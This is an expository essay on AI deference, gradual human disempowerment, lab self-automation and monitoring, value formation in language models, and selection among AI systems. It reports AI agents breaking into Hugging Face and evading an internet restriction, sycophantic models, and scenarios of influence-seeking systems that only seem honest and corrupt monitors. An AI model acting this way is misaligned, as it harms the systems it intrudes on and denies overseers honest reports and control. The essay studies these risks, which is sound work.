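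Deference can still be the best policy. If someone would be wrong 20% of the time on her own and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, she does better by always following the AI, even though she never catches its errors. But she may lose the ability to catch them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This wasn't a randomised trial, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

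### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* looked for harmful deference in 1.5 million everyday conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for three kinds of distortion. The study's example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her picture of reality by leading her to think that the forest is degraded scrub. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it might distort her actions, if she has no time to write to the planners herself and sends an AI-written comment that doesn't express what she thinks.

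Severe cases were rare. The study found the potential for severe distortion of reality, the most common kind, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example is the AI confirming a delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this potential. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

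Personal matters carried much more risk than technical ones. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. Users generally asked for this kind of help. They wanted to know who was right in a quarrel, or exactly what to write to a partner and how many hours to wait before sending it. They seldom pushed back against the answer. When the AI distorted reality, it was usually by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed.

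Among conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones also received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were above average even where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted against their own values, partly because the sign of this was often that the user expressed regret. The high ratings could create a bad incentive for a company that trains its AI on user ratings. The study therefore tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answer out of as many as 32 made such replies neither much more nor much less common, so training of this kind apparently does little to correct the problem.

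The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The rise was clearest from about June 2025, though these cases stayed below 10%. The rate also increased within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the rise. Other possible explanations are that different people started leaving ratings or that users became more willing to confide in the chatbot. The study does not attribute the rise to any particular model.

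These rates measure the potential for harm in single conversations, not how many people came to harm. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user values, whether she later asked a friend, or whether she sent the message. Clear signs that users had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and clear signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so. The study also didn't compare users with people who took their quarrels to friends or fortune-tellers, so it can't show whether AI made users' judgement worse than it would otherwise have been.

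### When people can no longer judge the results

People can correct bad decisions if they eventually see that the results are bad. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes how they could lose this ability. An AI system can learn to win votes by trying thousands of messages and measuring which ones work. It can't learn in the same way to help voters decide whether a candidate would create the kind of society they want, because it has no quick way to measure whether it succeeded.

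In Christiano's account, the measures gradually stop reflecting what people care about. Companies that once profited by serving customers start to profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People notice some of this and choose better measures, but choosing them also becomes too complicated, so they hand that job to AI systems as well. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. The problem is easy to miss because people do get richer for a while.

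Societies already rely on bad measures. Schools teach to the test and managers make quarterly accounts look better than they should, but auditors, journalists and competitors expose enough of this to limit the damage. AI could help them expose it too. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose almost all control. The long decline would then be an unstable stage between these two outcomes. Christiano conceded that it could be brief, and thought it most likely that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

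Much depends on whether AI can help people judge its work as fast as that work becomes harder to judge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) offers some evidence. The company asked teams of AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the result with the weak supervisor alone and the result of training the strong model on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also written the scoring rules, and writing them would be the hardest part in the cases that worry Christiano.

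The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and such a system would score well because good scores would win it more trust and work. If people then gave the most responsibility to the systems that seemed most honest, they would also reward systems that were good at seeming honest. Automated monitors wouldn't necessarily solve this, because training could make them seek influence too. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, but said he didn't know how often.

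### Companies that nobody can steer

Andrew Critch doubts that giving each AI system good goals would be enough. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells the story of a "production web". Software companies sell an AI assistant for managers, which turns out to do the managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, start to trade mainly with one another because they can agree on deals faster. They replace their remaining workers, who get generous pensions, and stop using banks, which are too slow.

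People have little reason to object at first, since the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. Regulators can't follow payments that no longer pass through banks. Company boards can't tell whether the business is serving people or only keeping them quiet, and lawsuits fail because courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are getting a good deal. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The web eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need to survive.

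Critch then varies the story. In one version, the assistant automates engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries attract the companies by requiring less, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

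But competition may not have to produce companies that nobody controls. A company whose AI managers faithfully served its shareholders could be as automated and trade as fast as one that nobody controls. Critch's ending is still possible if the harm falls on everyone. Fishing companies run by people have emptied fishing grounds while each served its owners, and faithful AI managers could deplete rivers and soil in the same way. Governments would have to set shared limits, as they do for fish. Critch wants less competitive pressure as well as AI systems that care about human survival.

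The story's weakest assumption is that governments never catch up. Regulators could use AI too, and courts could refuse to enforce contracts between companies that didn't keep records people can read. Countries with looser rules would undermine these measures, but large markets could refuse to buy from companies based there. The production web becomes much more likely if governments don't act until their citizens rely on it for food and power.

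### How far AI laboratories have gone

AI companies have delegated more of their work to AI than almost anyone else, and in 2026 two of them published figures. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also rated its research and development on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where it "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

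| Company and measure (2026) | Share | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code written by Claude, May | over 80% | Set goals, gave directions and reviewed |
| Anthropic: research and development at level 3 or above, August | over 90% | Directed or supervised |
| Anthropic: research and development that Claude leads, August | 26% (under 1% in February) | Gave a general instruction and supervised |
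| Anthropic: research and development at level 5, August | none | – |
| OpenAI: research tasks that agents completed alone, October | 46% (2–4 hours), 35% (4–8 hours) | Helped with or did the rest |

The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's scale describes who did most of the work, while OpenAI counts tasks that agents finished without help. Both companies also assessed themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as messages between staff. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that evidence on this subject comes almost entirely from patchy information that companies choose to release.

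Claims about productivity are weaker still. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. It added that its earlier research had found people bad at answering such questions.

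Anthropic has a problem similar to the insurer's with code review. Its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck. Suppose writing takes 80% of a project's time and review 20%. If writing becomes eight times faster, the project takes 30% as long as before, and two-thirds of that is review. Any further gain must come mostly from faster review. Anthropic has added a Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. When the company tested it on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of the company's website.

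Machines also do most of the monitoring. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of these reach a person. Engineers also supervise the agents they set to work, so people see more than those 50. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Somebody would have to check a random sample of unblocked actions to find out.

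People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. The company tested how well Claude could help make these choices by finding 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asking Claude what to do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. The test favoured Claude, because it used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. One employee described days when everything breaks and he doesn't understand why, or what he has been doing.

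### The training pauses of 2026

The same companies paused some of this work when it went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, after another agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and using its most capable models with tools. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

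The pauses are good evidence that managers could still halt their most automated work, even at the height of a commercial race, but weaker evidence that they would know when to do so. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The pauses were also easier than many future ones would be, because they mainly affected models that customers weren't yet using. Switching off an AI system that runs hospital pharmacies would do immediate harm, so its managers would need much stronger evidence to do it. Competition also limits how long a company can pause. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead, and it wants several laboratories and countries to agree on a way of checking that everyone has stopped.

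### When delegation increases influence

Delegation doesn't always reduce a person's influence. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may use an AI system to read her lease, find an illegal charge and write to the landlord. She makes fewer detailed decisions than if she had struggled through the lease herself, but the outcome is closer to what she wants. *Who's in Charge?* likewise doesn't count losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, as disempowerment if people no longer need it to understand their situation or act on their values.

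A tenant with an AI lawyer benefits only if it acts in her interest, and she needs to be able to dismiss it when it doesn't. If she loses the case, she can try another system. But if her landlord has a better AI lawyer, she may end up with less influence than when neither of them had AI help. An AI that shops for her also needs watching, because its small biases may never cause a loss that she notices.

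It is harder for a whole society to dismiss its AI systems than for one tenant to do so. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have made a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from reversing the change. By then, AIs that didn't want it reversed would be doing almost everything.

People can keep the ability to dismiss an AI system by practising working without it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could leave them less able to recover from an emergency. A bank or hospital could run without its AI for one day a month, and would soon find out which decisions its staff could no longer make. This would cost money, and companies would be tempted to skip it if their competitors did,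 so regulators would probably have to require it.

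## How human values enter AI systems

When nobody checks an AI system's decisions any more, people can still influence them through the values the system picked up while being built. Those who claim that human values persist in what people build hope for this kind of influence. They assume that a machine can have values, which some philosophers of technology deny.

### Whether a value can be in a machine

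In 2020, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed that an object embodies a value if its makers designed it to serve that value and it does so, because of their design, when people use it properly. By this test, a sea dike embodies safety. A faulty pacemaker doesn't embody its wearer's well-being, because it fails to help, and a bread knife doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. The value an object embodies can also differ from the value people realise by using it, so one crash in freak conditions doesn't show that a car's design lacks safety.

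*The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024) argues that values can't be in an AI system if "AI" means only programs and computers, because a value is something people consider important and a program is a series of instructions. Johnson and Verdicchio think it makes sense to connect values with AI only if "AI" also covers the people who design it, use it and live with its effects. They give an example in which a program and a market together produced bias. A social network showed an advertisement for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men, even though its designers had made it gender-neutral. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so the job advertisement lost more of the auctions for their attention.

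A hiring tool shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Its designers wanted it to be fair, and they trained it on the careers of nurses the hospital had promoted. It ranks people with career gaps near the bottom, and most of them are mothers. By van de Poel's test, the program doesn't embody fairness, because it fails to achieve it. It doesn't embody prejudice against mothers either, because nobody designed it for that. But once the designers know about the pattern, they have a duty to change it. On Johnson and Verdicchio's account, the program contains only numbers attached to items on a CV, and the unfairness also involves the managers who used to promote nurses with unbroken careers, the recruiters who call only the top ten names, and the families in which mothers take most of the breaks. A second hospital could use the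 same program to find nurses who need retraining, and mothers might benefit.

The two sides would often recommend the same repairs, since van de Poel also treats an AI system as a combination of machines, people and rules. Johnson and Verdicchio argue most convincingly against the belief that better code is always enough. But if two programs in the same hospital, with the same recruiters, rank the same mothers differently, the programs must be the cause. How much of a system's fairness comes from its program matters a great deal for the long-run role of humans. A recruiter who picks good applicants from the bottom of the list supplies fairness that the program lacks, and the hospital would lose that fairness if it dismissed her.

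Language models fit van de Poel's test awkwardly, because they learn mostly from examples. He holds that a machine that picks up its values from its surroundings embodies none at first, and that a machine that adapts can lose values its designers gave it. His later chapter, *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, adds that systems that teach themselves are harder to control. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, some of whom set out to corrupt it, and the company shut it down in less than a day because it was posting racist messages. Nobody at Microsoft intended this, so by van de Poel's test Tay didn't embody racism. His test may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't help predict what a machine will do.

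*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value more practically, as any consideration about what is good or worthwhile that appears to influence a model's answer, judged from the answer alone. This definition suits the question of human influence better because it includes values that nobody meant to put into the model.

### From people to a language model

A model's training starts with learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. To predict the next line of a quarrel over an inheritance, it has to pick up what people think brothers and sisters owe each other. The values come from people who write in public, mainly in a few languages. English made up about 93% of the words in the training text of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For GPT-3's predecessor, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. Trhlik, O'Flynn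 and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that Reddit's users are very unlike the general population. Much of what people value is missing from the text, because people seldom write about things like sitting with a sick neighbour. The text also includes writing by both admirable people and swindlers, and doesn't reliably indicate whose example to follow.

Companies then pay people to compare answers, and train the model to give the kind that raters prefer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. These raters agreed about 73% of the time, and training on their choices reduces such disagreement to a single score for each answer. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If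 60% of raters like blunt medical advice and 40% like it gentle, the odds are 1.5 and the difference is about 0.41. Training favours answers with higher scores but penalises moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, training in theory multiplies the model's original odds of giving blunt advice by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a model that was blunt half the time would become blunt 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer gentle advice.

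Ratings also reward responses that please users in the moment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Claude's users also tended to approve of conversations that risked misleading them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that an AI that follows people's revealed preferences differs from one that serves their interests or values. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, adds that preferences may rest on prejudice, false information or people having grown used to oppression. He argues that ethics includes asking what people ought to prefer, which a count of preferences leaves out.

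AI companies also use written principles to try to cover some of what ratings miss. Anthropic has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a document called a constitution. A model then replaces some of the human raters by judging which answers fit the document better. The 2023 version drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. The values come from the staff who write the principles and choose their sources, though outsiders can read and criticise the result. In 2023 Anthropic also asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, and roughly half of the content in that draft overlapped with the company's own.

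A principle loses precision when a model has to apply it. Johnson and Verdicchio observe that doctors did not connect respect for persons with informed consent until the 1970s, so a constitution written in 1960 could have included respect for persons and still let doctors experiment on patients without asking them. Principles also conflict. Tasioulas argues that some choices between values have no single best answer, such as the choice between a career in teaching and one in surgery. A judge who weighs mercy against consistency may face the same difficulty. A model must still give an answer in such cases, even though its constitution may not determine which one.

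Customers and governments add their own requirements. A bank that rents a model to talk to its customers wants it to be tactful and to avoid saying anything that could lead to a lawsuit. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the European Union bans some manipulative systems. These requirements give influence to paying customers and to lawmakers in large markets, but little to language communities too small or poor to interest a company. They also favour values that can be defined in a contract or regulation. A company can satisfy a rule against dangerous medical advice by having its model refuse to discuss medicine, which protects the company but may leave a worried parent without help.

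### The values Claude shows in conversation

Huang and colleagues, all at Anthropic, studied the values that a trained model expresses in conversation. They took 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each one. For example, if someone complained about a job that didn't suit him and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". Human checkers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

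The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), which seem to describe how a good assistant behaves more than a broader outlook on life. Other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. In about 43% of the conversations it supported the values that users expressed, and in about 5% it resisted them, mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical material. Huang and colleagues took a few rare and undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", as possible signs that users had bypassed the model's safeguards.

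Many of the labels fit "helpful, harmless and honest", the three words that guided Claude's training. For instance, "child safety" counts as harmlessness and "epistemic humility" as honesty. This is some evidence that written principles affect behaviour, though the three words are so broad that almost any decent value would fit one of them.

The main weakness is that Claude evaluated its own responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to value helpfulness may identify it too often. The company was also studying its own product. In addition, the method can't determine whether Claude or the user expressed a value first. When Claude supported a user, it expressed the same value as the user in about a fifth of cases. This could be a sensible response or flattery, and the study doesn't establish which.

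### Making models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values that language models' polite conversation might not reveal. They described 500 possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders.

Each outcome then received an average score, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance of choosing x over y was modeled as Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x scores one point more than y and both spreads are 1, the AI should pick x about 76% of the time. Such scores predict choices well only if the choices are consistent, and larger models chose more consistently. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of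 the triples tested. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

Some of GPT-4o's choices were disturbing. They implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny valuing one country's people over another's. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values. More reassuringly, they tended to reject outcomes that gave AI coercive power. More capable models had more similar scores, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text.

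The exchange rates between lives need caution because modest errors in the scores produce large errors in the rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the score of N lives with the curve a ln N + b, so the rate grows exponentially with the difference between scores. If two countries have curves with the same slope, a = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between their scores means that ten lives in one equal one life in the other. A gap of 0.80 would make the rate only five to one.

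Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such scores hold when a model is working on a task. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Including a separate test on countries, they collected more than 1.2 million choices. The broad order stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, so saving a life still ranked far above receiving money. The finer order varied more, and the table shows how many outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks and how far the ratio between two outcomes' scores typically moved.

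| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Largest ratio divided by smallest (median pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

Preferences about human life were among the least stable across settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one person's death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a result from one setting gives little assurance of what a model will prefer in another. They tested only English and a few kinds of writing, and they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. People also argue differently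 in an essay than on Reddit without changing their values, although few would reverse their position on whether to save a life.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models, producing scores that correctly predicted 94% of new choices. They then held writing contests in which a model was told that, if its essay won, a sponsor would pay for something it had ranked either high or low. Other models compared the essays in pairs, one written for each kind of prize, without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, the essay written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Essays written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

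This counts against reading the scores as goals that a model pursues whenever it can. It doesn't show that the models have no values, since a good surgeon operates with equal care on people she likes and dislikes. In another part of the experiment, models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a contest that named no cause. So an aversion to harm, which companies deliberately train into models, affected their work even though their finer preferences did not.

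### Comparing models with whole countries

Other researchers ask models questions from surveys of people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models' answers with national survey results. All five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking later models to answer as someone from a named country brought their answers closer to those of that country's people for 71% to 81% of countries.

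An average can hide disagreement within a country, so newer tests compare the full spread of answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4 and three other models, using 101 questions and 13 countries, including Egypt and Mexico. The usual objection to such studies is that questionnaires designed for people give unstable results when models answer them. Trhlik and colleagues list earlier work in which the results changed with the language of the questions, their order or the answer format.

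They also found that a model's home country does not reliably predict which countries it favours. Earlier research had suggested that ChatGPT favours rich Western countries, but in their own test an American, a French and a Chinese model all leaned towards poorer countries when asked questions such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. All five models in the test were more favourable to rich countries when they had no task than when they were writing a video script, so an audit that asks questions without giving the model a task may exaggerate bias towards rich countries.

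Models contain more information about cultural differences than their default answers suggest, and a model that represents Jordanian values accurately can still answer as a Dane would. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how three models represent 43 countries internally with the values that people in those countries report. Across all 903 pairs of countries, the distance between two countries in a model's representations correlated with the distance between their reported values at 0.28 for Gemma, 0.34 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen. For geographical distance, the correlation was 0.25. The models' representations therefore predict which countries have similar values at least as well as geography does, though this comparison uses only one of several ways to summarise a culture.

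### Whether AI is a product of human culture

The optimistic argument is that a language model can get its values only from people. It learned about promises and cruelty from people who wrote about them or rated its answers. The written record also includes the views of outvoted minorities and of reformers whom their own generation ignored, so a model can draw on moral traditions that none of its makers share. People then choose among the finished models, and companies keep building on the ones that customers like. On this view, AI is a product of human culture, as a legal system is. Running on a computer doesn't change that, just as moving a law from parchment to a disk doesn't change the law. Similarly, a foster child's values are no less real because she got them from people whose genes she doesn't share. Machines could therefore carry on human culture even if they did most of the world's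 thinking.

The studies give this argument some support. Huang and colleagues found that every value on two standard psychological lists of human values had a counterpart in Claude's answers. If the values came from shared text, one would also expect the growing similarity between models that Mazeika and colleagues measured, and the rough map of national values inside Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

A machine's values can come from people without being values that most people hold, or that anyone would want a powerful machine to have. Slot machines and war propaganda are also products of human culture. Selection by customers can produce bad traits as well as good ones. People successfully bred wolves into dogs that enjoy human company, but they also bred pugs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked flat faces. Customers can select a model for flattery in the same way. Customers also have this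 influence only while people make the choice, so it is unclear whether human values would last if AI chose its own successors.

Critics also object that imitating a value is different from holding it. A model that has read the letters of swindlers and their victims can write convincingly as either. Human influence, though, depends more on how reliably a model acts on a value than on whether it holds it. A shopkeeper who is honest only because customers count their change behaves like a truly honest one until a customer stops counting. The evidence so far is that models are reliable about broad matters, such as preferring life to money, and much less so about the subtler choices that make up most everyday work. That may be good enough for a chatbot whose user can see when an answer is wrong, but it is a weak basis for trusting an unsupervised system.

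A small number of companies also decide which human values enter AI systems. Tasioulas complains that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites choose these values, largely beyond democratic control. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler, and the company blamed a change it had made to the software behind the chatbot's replies. A few employees had changed what millions of people would read, and they could change it back just as quickly. Gabriel thinks AI needs fair principles that people with different beliefs could widely support. Mazeika and colleagues tried to bring a model's preferences closer to those of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to discuss public questions. They report less political bias afterwards, including on questions outside the training. But their assembly was simulated, with members built from census profiles. A real assembly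 would be slower and more expensive, but its members could object to the result.

Behaviour in tests may not match behaviour elsewhere, and this is the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI had already published its principles when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and studies of polite conversation would hardly have predicted the break-in. An agent that works alone for hours with passwords and tools has opportunities to misbehave that a chatbot never has. Forced-choice tests can cover some of these situations, but only by describing them. Huang and colleagues' method observes real use, but it needs large numbers of conversations with a model that is already on sale, so it can't identify problems before a new model is in use.

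## Whether those values last as AI builds and selects its successors

Today's models learn their values mostly from what people write and how they rate answers, but later models will learn more from earlier models. AI systems already write training text, compare answers and produce code for their own developers. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that distillation was an important part of building DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and that OpenAI alleges DeepSeek learned from ChatGPT. Human values could fade along such a chain if competition favours systems that do less for people, or if each generation learns imperfectly from the one before. Either would be value drift, a change nobody chose in the values a system acts on.

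### How selection could work on AI

Natural selection doesn't require genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ (variation), later ones resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet all three. Chrome spread at the expense of Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Chrome.

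AI systems also meet the conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different limits. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the designs and data that worked before. Customers then select among the systems by adopting some and abandoning others.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems he calls selfish, whose behaviour spreads their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intend it to. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and more. If the second company earns more as a result, competitors will copy its agents.

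His case that selection will happen is stronger than his case about what it will favour. Agents that break the law have an advantage only where courts seldom catch them or fines are low. Employers who learned that their agent had deceived a court might wonder whether it was deceiving them too.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined competition among software copies of human minds. To save money, they hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally to make their personal decisions. A mind that still does these things itself falls behind those that outsource them. The economy could end up rich and complex with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but those who never joke, dance or play displace those who do.

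Bostrom wants to show that past progress doesn't guarantee more, and he doesn't predict either outcome. People enjoy music and play partly because these helped their ancestors show off their health or talent. But lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and future employers might inspect a mind directly, so display could stop being worth the effort.

### A small advantage over many generations

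Even a slight advantage can decide such a competition if it lasts long enough. Suppose AI-run companies spend 10% of their income on human concerns, such as consulting the neighbours before they build, and 90% on expansion. A variant spends 8% and 92%. If companies multiply in proportion to the share of income they spend on expansion, the variant grows by a factor of 92/90 relative to the others each generation, or about 2.2%. Starting from a share p of all the companies, it becomes the majority after ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(92/90) generations.

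| Variant's starting share | Generations until it is the majority | If a generation lasts a month | If a generation lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 210 | 17.5 years | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 315 | 26 years | 10 months |
| One in a million | 629 | 52 years | 21 months |

The change would be hard to notice early on. The variant gains only 0.02 percentage points per generation when it has 1% of the market, compared with about 0.55 points when it has half. It takes 110 generations to go from 1% to 10%, but only another 100 to reach 50%.

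Even if the variant completely replaced the original, spending on human concerns would fall only from 10% to 8%, which people might hardly mind. But the process can repeat. A later variant could spend 6%, and another 4%, until companies spent only as much on people as was profitable.

How soon this might happen depends on what counts as a generation. Hendrycks thinks AI systems might eventually modify themselves thousands of times an hour, so millions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. Copying a finished model is quick, but selection can't favor one exact copy over another because they are identical. Training a new leading model still takes months and a lot of computing. Changing a model's instructions takes minutes, so selection could alter how companies use AI much sooner than it alters the models themselves.

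### Breeding, buying and halting the competition

One reply to Hendrycks is that developers select AI models deliberately, as farmers breed animals, and can reject a model that treats people badly. This describes current practice well. Breeding can do harm, but breeders can sometimes undo it. American farmers bred Holstein cows for milk for decades, and the cows became less fertile. In 2003 the index used to choose bulls began to include their daughters' fertility, and the decline later stopped. The farmers could correct their mistake because they could count calves and still controlled which cows bred.

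Developers may find it hard to measure whether a model cares about people, and Hendrycks shares Christiano's worry that systems could succeed by only seeming good. Similarly, barnyard grass in Asian rice fields came to look like young rice because farmers pulled out the weeds they could recognise. If AI systems eventually choose their own successors, the systems making the choice will themselves have been shaped by earlier selection.

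Another reply is that customers favor companies that are useful to people. In the example, companies that spend 10% on human concerns would keep pace if their better reputation increased their growth by 2.2%. That would be easy if all their customers were people who noticed the difference. If people made up only a tenth of the market, they would have to give the more considerate companies 22% more business to have the same effect. This protection weakens as people's share of spending falls.

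Governments could also change what competition rewards. Bostrom suggests taxing efficient but joyless kinds of mind and subsidising the kinds people value. In the example, a 2.2% tax on the money the variant uses to expand would cancel its advantage. But a country that imposed the tax would grow more slowly than one that didn't, so selection would start again between countries.

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) acknowledges that one could be good, bad or neutral. Ending the competition this way therefore carries a serious risk, because a bad singleton would have no rival to defeat it and no neighbour to shelter its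 opponents.

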